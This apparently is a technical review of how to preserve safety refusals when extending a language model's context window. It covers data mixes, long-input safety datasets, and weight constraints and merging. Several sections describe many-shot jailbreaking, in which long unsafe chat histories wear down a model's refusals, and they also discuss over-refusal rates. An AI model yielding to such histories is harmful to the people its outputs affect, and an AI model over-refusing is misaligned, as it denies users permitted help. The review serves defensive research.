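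Adding more safety data does not always make a model safer. When Llama 3 was trained on mathematics, its rate of harmful responses on one jailbreak test rose from 0.9 to 8.1 per cent as the safety share increased from 10 towards 30 per cent. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data blurs what the model has learned about safety, but they did not test this explanation. *DataRx* (2026) similarly found that a few Aegis examples made attacks much less successful, but that adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain.

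Fang and colleagues' tenth is a share of examples rather than tokens, and their other examples were short. If the other examples were instead the long SFT examples from the worked calculation, a tenth of the examples would be about 0.05 per cent of all tokens and 2 per cent of the response tokens. Fang and colleagues also did not report false refusals, so some of the apparent safety could come from models that refuse too much.

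Several other trials show that false refusals depend strongly on the mix. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese-language model whose refusal examples were increased to 1,539 while the amount of general data stayed the same. The general share fell from 49 to 11 per cent, and false refusals nearly doubled. By contrast, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that raising the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, while keeping safety examples at 4,000, preserved capabilities better but made the model less safe. The number of safety examples alone is therefore a poor guide to their effect.

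The most direct way to reduce over-refusal is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) added one such prompt for every harmful prompt. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest prompts, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 2.1 to 5.1 per cent. Across the training variants, refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks fell from 74–84 per cent to 30–51 per cent. Many developers would accept that trade-off, though the model still refused a lot of harmless prompts.

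Developers can also add safety data earlier, during pre-training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that base models were safest under ordinary sampling when safety data was introduced 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pre-training. With a decoding method designed to steer the model towards safe text, introducing it from the start worked best. Neither result covers the long-document stage.

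### When generic safety data does not help

An experiment from September 2026 casts doubt on protecting a model by adding safety data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small chat models on 1,000 harmless examples in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate, such as sharing research data with other scientists. The models then gave bad advice about personal data, such as that of an app's users, with misaligned responses rising from 0.2–2.4 per cent to 12–31 per cent.

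Bakman and colleagues added between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples to the training data. Even 4,000 examples, four times the size of the original training set, did not reliably reduce the problem, but about 50 examples of good advice on privacy brought the rate back to its original level.

This failure has a different cause from the forgetting expected in context extension. The models learned a behaviour that was right in one setting and carried it over to questions that looked similar. Bakman and colleagues found that training shifted the models' internal representations of both kinds of question in a similar direction, and that applying the same shift to the original models made them give bad advice too. General refusal examples don't correct this behaviour, because the privacy questions are ordinary requests for advice. By contrast, continued pre-training on long documents teaches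 no particular way of answering users. If refusals fade there because nothing reinforces them, adding refusal examples provides that reinforcement. Fang and colleagues' results support this for ordinary fine-tuning, provided the examples are good.

The warning applies more directly to long-input SFT. Its examples typically pair a document with a question and train the model to answer using the document, which is right for a contract but can be wrong for a manual on making weapons. A model could carry the habit over to harmful documents, and short safety prompts may look too different from the long examples to prevent it. This is an inference, because Bakman and colleagues did not test long inputs. It is still a good reason to include harmful requests about documents in the safety data rather than rely on more short ones.

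General safety tests can also miss this kind of problem. After the training on data sharing, all four models gave misaligned responses to fewer than 1 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Bakman and colleagues produced a similar loss of fairness towards groups of people without artificial data, by training on 391 harmless examples in which the model had to choose between options. The examples came from Dolly, a public instruction dataset.

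### Choosing a ratio by small trials

A developer can choose a ratio in two rounds, one for long and short text and one for safety data.

1. For each stage, record the mix in examples, tokens and tokens that count towards the loss. Check these figures again after any sampling weights have taken effect.
2. Compare two or three shares of long text during the extension. Gao and colleagues used 5 billion tokens per trial. Put every resulting model through the same SFT before testing it.
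3. Keep the best of these and vary the safety data in SFT. Include a trial with none, and increase the amount in large steps. Hold the total number of training tokens constant, along with the ratio of long to short general data.
4. For the most promising amounts, vary the number of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) did this with a grid of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 such prompts, and chose 1,200 of each.
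5. Measure violations and false refusals on both short and long prompts. The Manacá developers used sets of only 16 and 34 prompts in their early rounds, where a single response changes the result by 3 to 6 points. Several hundred prompts per condition would be safer.
6. Set a limit on false refusals before looking at the results, then choose the mix with the lowest violation rate within it.
7. Repeat the best two mixes with new random seeds and fresh prompts, and confirm the choice on the full-sized model. Llama 3's results suggest that trials on a small model will overstate how much safety data a larger one needs.

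Here are invented results from the third step, for a developer who will accept at most 10 per cent false refusals:

| Safety share of response tokens | Violations, short | Violations, long | False refusals, short | False refusals, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 28% | 4% | 5% |
| 2% | 4% | 22% | 5% | 6% |
| 5% | 3% | 19% | 7% | 9% |
| 15% | 2% | 18% | 21% | 30% |

A 5 per cent share of safety data is the best choice within the limit on false refusals. Violation rates are lowest at 15 per cent, but the model trained on that mix refuses nearly a third of harmless long prompts. At 5 per cent, the violation rate on long prompts is still 19 per cent, and tripling the safety data lowers it by only one percentage point. If all the safety examples in these trials were short, the developer should next keep the share at 5 per cent and replace some of the short examples with long ones.

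## Building safety examples with long inputs

When short safety examples stop reducing violations on long prompts, a developer can try safety examples with long inputs. Each example contains a document or conversation history of thousands of tokens, a risky request and a safe response. The best-documented public set improved the safety scores of all six models trained on it, but a version without the documents produced more than 60 per cent of the improvement. The effect may also weaken as inputs get longer. Meta reports that long examples made Llama 3 resistant to unsafe material in its context, whereas Anthropic found that similar training only increased the input length at which the model failed.

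### The Fudan dataset

Researchers at Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Huawei built the set. The first version, described in *LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), had 11,000 examples from four kinds of task. The version in the revised paper, *LongSafety*, has 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. The number of tasks is given as ten in the abstract but eight in the body. The abstract is probably wrong, because the appendix explains how to build eight tasks and it is the accompanying benchmark that has ten.

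In a small experiment that motivated the work, the researchers extended the context window of Llama-2-7B-chat to 16,000 tokens by rescaling its position encoding. They then put irrelevant text of various lengths before the questions in SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. The model's scores fell clearly as the text got longer. But models with rescaled position encodings also get worse at harmless tasks on long inputs, so the drop may not be specific to safety.

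Huang and colleagues sort their examples by which part is harmful. In the first kind, a harmless text comes with a harmful question. For one such task, GPT-4 proposed controversial political topics and the researchers looked up a Wikipedia entry for each. The prompt combines the entry with a request, in the voice of an affected group, to attack the topic. Another model, Qwen2-72B, wrote the target responses to a fixed standard, and the researchers checked them.

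In the second kind, part of the text is harmful. The researchers wrote harmful statements and safe responses by hand, then inserted each statement into unrelated text of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. They varied its position in steps of 5 per cent of the text's length. The model has to find the statement and respond without endorsing it.

In the third kind, the whole text is harmful. The input is a long history of conversations in which the assistant behaves badly, and the target is a safe final response. The history is built from rejected responses in HH-RLHF, a public collection of response pairs in which people marked the better one, and the target is a preferred response from the same collection. Huang and colleagues had trouble collecting wholly harmful texts, so their dataset has too few examples of this kind.

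Some of the examples train the model to answer well instead of refusing. One task pairs medical exam questions with the relevant textbook chapter. In another, a long text mixes a character's crimes with good deeds, and the model has to pick out only the crimes, so refusing would be wrong. Such examples should help keep a model from learning to refuse every long input that contains something unpleasant.

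Two of the methods would let a developer lengthen an existing short safety dataset with almost no new writing. One puts 10 to 30 harmless conversations before a risky conversation that ends safely. The other takes a short question with a known safe answer, extracts its keywords and adds the Wikipedia introductions for them. The added text may have little to do with the harm, which is a drawback because the GPT-4o models in the Tsinghua experiments were much less safe with a document about the harmful subject than with unrelated text of the same length.

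Huang and colleagues trained on at most 32,000 tokens per example, which is less than the average example length. Truncating an example can remove the passage that the response is about. If a developer shortened the planted-statement examples by removing text from the middle, as the researchers did in their benchmark, a 64,000-token text would lose half of the positions where the statement could appear, and a 100,000-token text would lose about two thirds. With equal numbers of examples at the six lengths in the dataset, about a fifth would lose their statement, and these would train the model to object to something that is not in its input. Anyone who reuses the data should check for this after truncation.

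### Results of the training

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tracked two of these models for up to 1,000 training steps of eight examples each. Safety on both long and short inputs improved quickly until about step 400 and then levelled off. By then the models had seen 3,200 examples, or at most about 100 million tokens. Gao and colleagues used about fifty times as many tokens in each of their trials of context extension.

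The table shows the percentage of safe responses on the researchers' multiple-choice benchmark before and after training, with inputs limited to three lengths.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 49.8 → 64.8 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 48.8 → 56.0 | 49.2 → 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 48.8 → 52.2 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
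| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 40.2 → 46.2 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 37.4 → 44.9 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 44.3 → 51.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |

The average gain is just under 8 points at every length, although no training example was longer than 32,000 tokens. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, whose gain shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.4 and then 1.4. The averages may also overstate how well the training holds up at longer lengths, because three of the ten benchmark tasks have no texts longer than 32,000 tokens, and raising the limit leaves those questions unchanged.

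Training made Llama-3.2-3B less safe on partly harmful texts, where its share of safe responses fell from 52.5 to 43.5 per cent. The share rose from 56.7 to 66.2 per cent on harmless texts with harmful questions, and from 35.9 to 49.7 per cent on wholly harmful texts. The partly harmful category has roughly 400 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the fall is probably not due to chance. The other five models improved in this category by 1.5 to 8 points. A developer who looked only at Llama-3.2-3B's overall score, which rose by 3.4 points, would have missed the fall.

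The gains were also much larger on tasks that did not appear in the training data. Averaged over the six models, safe responses rose by 11.9 points on these unfamiliar tasks and 1.3 points on familiar ones. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of generalisation, which is reasonable, but the same pattern could arise if the models had simply become more likely to refuse. Refusing is the best available choice in one unfamiliar task, where the model reads a crime novel and has to explain how the criminal committed the crime and escaped the law, but it is the worst choice in the familiar task of listing crimes. The researchers did not test for false refusals, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

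The long examples improved safety on short prompts too. Qwen2.5-7B's score on SafetyBench rose from 59.9 to 79.4, and its score on SALAD-Bench, another safety test, rose from 7.3 to 41.7. Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score stayed at about 76, while its SALAD-Bench score rose from 5.9 to 27.6. None of the six models lost more than about half a point on MMLU.

Scores on LongBench, a set of ordinary long-input tasks, rose in all six models. This is reassuring for inputs of moderate length, but it does not rule out damage near the limit of a much longer window. *Apertus 1.5* reports that after SFT on sequences of 16,384 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model's RULER score at 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its short-input scores were unaffected. A developer who trains on safety examples capped at 32,000 tokens should check retrieval near the full window length afterwards, because a model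 that can no longer find a harmful passage can respond to it safely only by accident.

### Do the examples need their documents?

*LongSafety* concludes that combining short safety data with general long data is not enough to make a model safe on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this by training two models on general long examples from LongAlign mixed with one of four safety datasets, including a short version of their own dataset with the documents removed.

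| Safety data mixed with general long data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| Fudan examples without documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Fudan examples with documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The short version produced about 64 per cent of the full gain for Llama, or (50.4 − 43.2) / (54.5 − 43.2), and about 62 per cent for Qwen. Adding the documents raised the results by another 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen. With about 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each difference is around 4 points, though comparing the models question by question would narrow it. The documents probably do help, since both models improved with them. But the claim that short safety data is not enough is stronger than these results support.

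HH-RLHF and BeaverTails gave much smaller gains, and BeaverTails left Qwen slightly worse than before. Both datasets have short examples, but so does the Fudan set without its documents, so length cannot explain the difference in gains, though quality or subject matter probably can. Fang and colleagues found that BeaverTails made three of their four models much less safe even on short prompts.

The experiment lacks a model trained on general long data alone. Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary long examples change how a model behaves, so part of every gain in the table may have nothing to do with safety data. If G is the score after general long data alone, S the score with the short safety examples and F the score with the full ones, the share that the short examples achieve is

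share = (S − G) / (F − G)

The figures of 64 and 62 per cent use the untrained model's score in place of G. Other results in the paper allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Llama scored 50.6 per cent after training on the Fudan examples alone and 54.5 per cent with general long data added. If general long data alone also raised the score by 3.9 points, the short version's share would be only 44 per cent. For Qwen, adding the general data lowered the score from 66.5 to 63.7 per cent, and the same reasoning gives a share of 69 per cent. The 4 to 5 point advantage of the full examples over the short ones does not depend on G.

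Removing the documents may also have spoiled some of the examples, since a question about a statement hidden in a text makes little sense without the text. The scores on SALAD-Bench, which measures safety on short prompts, support this. Llama scored 33.7 after training on the full examples and 13.8 after training on the short version, and Qwen scored 35.7 and 14.7. Short examples that made sense should have worked at least as well as long ones on short prompts. A set written as short safety data from the start might therefore come closer to matching the long examples than this version did.

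The scoring adds another uncertainty, because the benchmark measures which response a model chooses from a set of options, not what it would write. Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the training with a user who claims to be a cybersecurity analyst and asks about hacking techniques. The paper shows the same refusal for both trained models because it prints the option each one chose.

Long examples that contain no risk do not seem to help. In *Don't Walk the Line*, the longer prompts that slightly weakened safety training were ordinary questions about Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning raised the model's helpfulness score by 0.07 points with these prompts included and by 0.03 without them. Long safety examples need to include something that the model should recognise and handle safely.

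### Meta's training against unsafe context

Meta focused on a narrower problem, unsafe material in the context that influences the model's next response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes SFT data that included examples of the model responding safely despite unsafe behaviour in the context. Meta reports that this greatly reduced the violation rate, even with the longest unsafe histories it tried, and had "little to no impact" on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

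Meta tested the result in two ways. In one test, the model received a long document containing information that someone could misuse, followed by questions about it. In a published example, the document describes the aims and principles of the Irish Republican Army, and the user asks for help infiltrating and manipulating the organisation. The other test checked whether a long chat history with unsafe exchanges affected the model's response to an unrelated prompt at the end.

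The largest model, Llama 3 405B, had lower violation and false refusal rates than one competing system. It was also much safer than a second system, but refused harmless prompts more often. The comparison is hard to check because Meta used internal tests and did not name the competitors. It also compares finished systems, so it does not show how much the long safety examples contributed. Meta did not publish violation rates from before and after adding those examples.

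Meta did not measure false refusals in its chat history test, where the training is most likely to cause them, because it had no harmless prompts for that test. A model trained to respond cautiously to unsafe histories could refuse a moderator who pastes in a long abusive conversation and asks for a summary, or a user who changes the subject after an unpleasant exchange. Meta's reported rates for short prompts and documents would not reflect these refusals.

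Smaller Llama models do not seem to have the same protection. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with unsafe chat histories that fit within 8,192 tokens. On three sets of harmful questions, their judges rated only 54 to 79 per cent of its responses as appropriate. On the set with the lowest score, the model had responded appropriately 92 to 95 per cent of the time without a history. Meta's training may have worked better on the 405-billion-parameter model, or Meta's test may have resembled its training data more closely. Either way, Llama 3's published results may not apply to the 8-billion-parameter model.

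### Prevention or delay

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports an attempt to fine-tune a model to refuse when its context contained a long run of unsafe behaviour. Anthropic writes that the training "merely delayed" failure. The model withstood more of this material than before, but it still failed once there was enough.

A formula explains the difference between delay and prevention. Let n be the amount of unsafe material in the context and L the model's loss on an unsafe response, so that a lower L means the model is more likely to give that response. Across several models, Anthropic found a relationship of the form

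L(n) = C · n^(−α)

Here C sets the starting level of resistance and α sets how fast it falls as n grows. As Ackerman and Panickssery describe it, Anthropic's fine-tuning raised C but left α unchanged. Multiplying C by k multiplies the amount of material needed to reach any given loss by k^(1/α). With a hypothetical α of 0.5, doubling C quadruples the amount of unsafe material needed to make the model fail.

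This matters for context extension because a model can still fail in the longer window after training has removed the failures from the old one. Suppose a model used to fail at the end of its 8,192-token window, and training delays the failure by a factor of four, to about 32,000 tokens. The developer would find no failures in the old window, but after an extension to 131,072 tokens, three quarters of the new window would lie beyond the failure point. This prediction follows from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it on a model before and after context extension.

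Ackerman and Panickssery found that training can lower α as well. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included unsafe histories followed by safe responses, ordinary conversations of up to 40 exchanges, and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. They included the puzzles to preserve that ability, since the model could otherwise resist bad examples by ignoring all examples.

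After the training, 96 to 99 per cent of the model's responses to the three sets of harmful questions were appropriate. Resistance no longer fell as the history grew on two of the sets, and it fell more slowly on the third. The model also refused fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and showed no significant loss of conversational quality on a standard test. However, judges who compared pairs of responses from long harmless conversations preferred the original model's responses more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think a more varied set of harmless examples would correct this.

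They suggest that their result differs from Anthropic's because they presented the unsafe histories in many different formats. Without that variety, they write, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set. Model size may also matter. Anthropic found that larger models often fail with a smaller amount of unsafe material, perhaps because they learn more readily from examples in the prompt.

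The length of the histories tested may also explain why Ackerman and Panickssery's results differ from Anthropic's finding that failure eventually returns. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and tested only up to that limit, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a window of 128,000. On the set where resistance still declined, they projected that failures would begin at about 32,000 tokens. They considered this safely beyond the window, but it is only a quarter of the way through. Their results therefore show strong protection on short histories but do not contradict Anthropic's finding. They acknowledge that the trend could change at greater lengths and suggest training on longer histories if it does.

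Input length still affects the safety of newer models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 resisted unsafe histories better than other models, but still failed more often as the histories grew. At the longest setting, their failure rates were 10.7 and 12.1 per cent. Their safety training is not public, so the result does not show how well training on long examples works. A developer should train and test on unsafe histories close to the new context limit, since results from shorter ones may not hold at that length.

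Some training against unsafe histories also increases false refusals. The same paper found a notable rise on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a training method called MUSE. It proposes instead adding a single fixed example of safe behaviour just before the model responds, which needs no training and keeps false refusals close to their original level. Anthropic likewise had less success with fine-tuning than with screening and modifying the prompt, which in one case cut the failure rate from 61 to 2 per cent. These alternatives to training protect only systems that the developer runs, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave them out.

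### Datasets since LongSafety

Most later work uses conversations or records of agents at work instead of long documents. It has produced useful ideas for building examples, but no later public dataset seems to combine risky requests, inputs of tens of thousands of tokens and a test for false refusals.

*MUSE* (2025) describes the preference data used in its method of the same name. Each example has a complete dialogue history, an unsafe response from the model and a safer rewrite by the same model. Some examples end at the turn where the model gave harmful help. Others end at an earlier turn that a search procedure had marked as high-risk, so that the model learns to respond safely earlier in the dialogue. Early turns are often ambiguous, and training a model to be cautious there could well explain some of the over-refusal.

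*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) introduces MINT-Safe, a training set of 500 single-question refusals and 11,270 dialogues with several images each. The accompanying training method generates several responses at each turn and compares their safety scores. It gives more weight to turns where the scores vary widely, because the model is inconsistent there and has the most to learn. A developer could choose long documents for training the same way, by sampling several responses to each and keeping the documents that produce both safe and unsafe responses.

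In a long record of an agent's actions, only one action may be harmful. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checks for forbidden events after every action and labels the entire run unsafe if it finds one, even if the final response is good. However, the method shortens the agent's context by keeping only recent turns in full and summarizing earlier actions, so the training gives the model little practice with very long histories.

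*ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark, but its design would also suit long preference pairs for training. An early part of an agent's record sets up a risk that becomes relevant only much later. The safe and unsafe versions are identical up to that later point and differ only in how the agent handles the risk. In the unsafe version it acts on the earlier material, and in the safe version it refuses or checks first. The Fudan examples have no such contrast because SFT shows the model only the good response.

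*TRACE* (2026), by contrast, trains only on short data. Each of its 400 preference pairs contains a single harmful request, a preferred refusal and a rejected response, and the preferred refusals have a median length of 14 words. The tests, however, use conversations with several turns. The paper acknowledges that the link between single requests and these conversations is assumed by the method rather than present in the data. Several turns can fit in a few thousand tokens, so success on such tests would not show that short pairs are enough for a 128,000-token window.

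Realistic long documents for safety examples remain scarce. For *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues placed unsafe samples in Wikipedia text. They describe the resulting dataset as a stress test, not a training corpus, and call for datasets from naturally occurring interactions. The long-input SFT stage in *Apertus 1.5* could have included safety examples, but long text makes up just 1 per cent of the stage's tokens and consists of synthetic tasks with checkable answers.

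### Assembling a new set

A developer can get more from each long document by using it twice, once with a risky request and once with a harmless one. Training on both versions prevents the model from using the document alone to decide whether to refuse. Some possible pairs are:

| Long input | Risky request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Court report on a fraud | Plan a similar fraud | List warning signs for customers |
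| Product manual with one dangerous instruction added | Explain how to do the job that the instruction covers | Summarise the warranty terms |
| Chat history with unsafe responses | A new harmful request | A cooking question |

The second pair needs particular care because the question about the job is innocent in itself. The model should give the safe method and warn about the planted instruction, not refuse. The third pair covers harmless prompts after an unsafe history, which Meta's tests did not include.

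Chat histories also require a change to which turns count towards the training loss. Many SFT programs count every assistant turn, which, with an unsafe history, would train the model to produce the behaviour the example is meant to prevent. Ackerman and Panickssery counted only the final safe response. They also tried counting some of the unsafe responses, on the theory that this would help the model tell an invented assistant from itself. Resistance improved a lot, but they abandoned the method as too dangerous because the model might learn the unsafe behaviour.

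The target responses matter as much as the documents. Meta found that safety data bought from vendors could contain errors and inconsistencies, especially where its policies were subtle, so it built annotation tools to catch them. It also wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals and rewrote older examples to match. For preference pairs, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training worked particularly well when the two responses were very different in meaning, as measured by an embedding model. Two refusals that differ only slightly in politeness would teach the model little about safety.

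The examples should range in length up to the limit of the new window, but most can be fairly short. Suppose a developer makes 3,200 examples, the number at which the Fudan gains levelled off, for a model with a window of 131,072 tokens. If half have about 8,000 tokens, a quarter 32,000 and a quarter 120,000, the set contains about 134 million tokens, and the longest quarter accounts for more than 70 per cent of them. A developer with less compute could reduce that quarter first, as long as a few hundred examples remain near the limit. The harmful material should appear at varying depths, and the request should come sometimes before the document and sometimes after it.

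Before training, the developer should set aside one whole type of task, along with its documents, for testing. If the test used new questions about training documents, the model could score well because it had memorized which documents required caution.

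## Limiting how far the weights move

Besides adding safety examples to the training data, a developer can protect refusals by restricting training so that it changes the model's behaviour or weights less, or by averaging the old and new weights afterwards. These methods suit a developer who extends a model that already refuses harmful requests, or who runs long-input SFT after safety training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best of these methods kept unsafe responses below 1 per cent where plain training led to as many as 66 per cent. Researchers have tried related methods during context extension, but mainly to protect performance on short tasks, and safety results are hard to find.

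### Two constraints

Let θ stand for the weights during training and θ_a for the aligned weights at the start. L_long is the loss on long documents and L_safe the loss on a set of safety examples. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two constraints for ordinary fine-tuning. Applied to long documents, they are:

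Loss constraint: minimise L_long(θ) subject to L_safe(θ) ≤ ε₁

Weight constraint: minimise L_long(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ_a‖ ≤ ε₂

The loss constraint needs safety examples throughout training. Developers can replace the bound with a penalty and minimise L_long + β·L_safe, which amounts to mixing in safety data with weight β. The weight constraint needs only a copy of the aligned weights, so anyone who has downloaded the model can use it. However, distance between weights has no fixed relation to refusals, so the developer has to find a suitable ε₂ by testing.

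The theory predicts that the loss constraint can be cheap. It limits the loss of capability to at most

β · Σ p(x) · KL(x)

The sum covers inputs x that occur in both the safety set and the new training data. p(x) is the input's share of the safety set, and KL(x) measures how much the two sets' desired outputs for x differ. A safety set of short harmful requests and a training set of long books share almost no inputs, so the bound is close to zero. The bound assumes that the model can represent both behaviours perfectly and that training finds the best solution, so a real model would probably lose some capability.

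The safety guarantee weakens as the safety set becomes less like the prompts on which the model should stay safe. A set of short prompts shares no inputs with long risky prompts, so the theory gives no useful guarantee about refusals on long inputs.

With the weight constraint, the safety loss can rise by at most ε₂ times the steepest rate at which it changes near the aligned weights. It is harder to keep the constraint from also limiting capability. Let g be the size of the gradient of the new loss at the aligned weights and C an upper bound on how sharply that loss curves. The paper proves that training lowers the new loss by at least g²/2C, but only if ε₂ is at least g/C. Under a tighter limit, the same argument guarantees a reduction of only g·ε₂ − C·ε₂²/2, which shrinks to zero as ε₂ does. A model that predicts text beyond its old window very badly probably has a large g, so its weights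 may have to move far for it to learn.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues found that the weight constraint limited capability more than the loss constraint did. But they used general instructions as their alignment data, measured loss rather than refusals, and did not test context extension.

### Results from ordinary fine-tuning

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resemble them. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, film review sentiment, or Python code, and used Llama Guard 3 to classify its responses to three sets of harmful prompts.

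| Method | What it does | Unsafe after maths | Unsafe after sentiment | Unsafe after code | Maths solved | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| DER | Preserves outputs on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples, with a forgetting step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 20.1% |
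| A-GEM | Blocks updates that raise the safety loss | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| LwF | Preserves internal representations of the new data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | Merges weights after training | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 14.6% |

Alssum and colleagues recommend DER (dark experience replay). It stores the aligned model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, on a few hundred safety examples, then penalises the squared difference between these and the logits of the model being fine-tuned. On clean data, DER had little advantage over the other replay methods. Refresh Learning left slightly fewer unsafe responses than DER, though it lowered accuracy on the sentiment task from 95.4 to 87.3 per cent, and A-GEM preserved more task performance.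 When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, DER left between 1.7 and 5.9 per cent of responses unsafe, compared with 6.8 to 16.6 per cent for A-GEM.

EWC, the method closest to a weight constraint, gave the worst balance between safety and capability. A stronger penalty might have prevented more unsafe responses after training on maths, but the one used had already reduced the number of programming problems solved from 34 to 14 out of 164. This fits the theory's prediction that restricting weights reduces capability more.

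DER also made the model more cautious. In the experiments with some harmful data, the model refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless prompts that look risky, compared with about 1 per cent after plain fine-tuning. With LwF (learning without forgetting), which needs no safety data, it refused only 1 to 3 per cent. But after LwF maths training in which a fifth of the data was harmful, 55.6 per cent of the model's responses were unsafe.

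Mistral-7B also became less safe after fine-tuning on each of the three tasks. In a comparison of methods on maths, it gave unsafe responses to 83.7 per cent of harmful prompts after plain fine-tuning and to 7.1 per cent with DER. The maths score was only slightly lower with DER, falling from 49.8 to 48.2. The paper does not state whether the data in that comparison was clean.

None of these experiments involved context extension. They used at most 10,000 short examples and changed the weights only through small LoRA matrices, whereas context extension can train every weight on billions of tokens. The protection might weaken over that much training.

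### Preserving outputs during context extension

*LongReD* (2025), the closest published method that does apply to context extension, adds two objectives to training on long documents. One trains the new model to match the original on short texts, and the other is meant to carry the original's behaviour over from short texts to long ones. The aim is to preserve short-text ability, not refusals. A developer could adapt the method by including risky prompts among the short texts, which would make it resemble DER.

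Long risky prompts are harder to include because the original model cannot respond sensibly beyond its old window. One possible solution is to record the original model's response to a short harmful request, then train the extended model to give the same response when the request follows a long, unrelated document. This would not work for requests whose meaning depends on the document.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) instead constrains the internal representations associated with refusal while a model learns a new task. Stronger constraints made jailbreaks less successful, but beyond a certain point they made the model less useful. The method is designed for ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer would need to retune the constraint's strength for context extension.

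### Merging the weights afterwards

Weight merging lets a developer extend the model without a constraint and then move it part of the way back:

new = aligned + λ(extended − aligned)

With λ = 0 the result is the aligned model, and with λ = 1 it is the extended one. Here is an example with three weights and λ = 0.5:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
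| Aligned | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Extended | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Merged | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

Merging therefore limits how far the weights move, as a weight constraint does, but the developer can try several values of λ without retraining. The formula applies when the extended model started from the aligned one. If it started from the base model, moving towards the extended model would also remove some of the safety training.

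*LongRecipe* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested merging on context extension. The researchers extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens, trained it briefly on general instructions and code to restore lost abilities (the "replay" in the table), and then averaged its weights equally with those of the original model.

| Test | Original | After extension | After replay | After merging |
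|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 71.4 | 42.7 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 37.5 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 29.3 |

Merging improved all three scores, and the merged model still scored 74.5 on RULER. Although merging averaged the weights of the original model and the one after replay, the code score ended well above the midpoint between the two models' scores, and the GSM8K score ended below it. Merging could also restore more or less than half of any lost refusals, and Hu and colleagues did not include a safety benchmark. A developer should measure refusals and long-input performance at several values of λ, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

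Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a commercial model that relied heavily on merging and has 111 billion parameters and a context window of 256,000 tokens. After extending the window, Cohere trained six specialised versions, including one for safety and one for long inputs, and averaged their weights. It did this after SFT and again after preference training. Merging lowered performance by an average of 1.8 per cent compared with the specialised versions. Cohere also found that training specialised versions on short sequences damaged long-input abilities, and that merging them with the original model recovered much of the loss.

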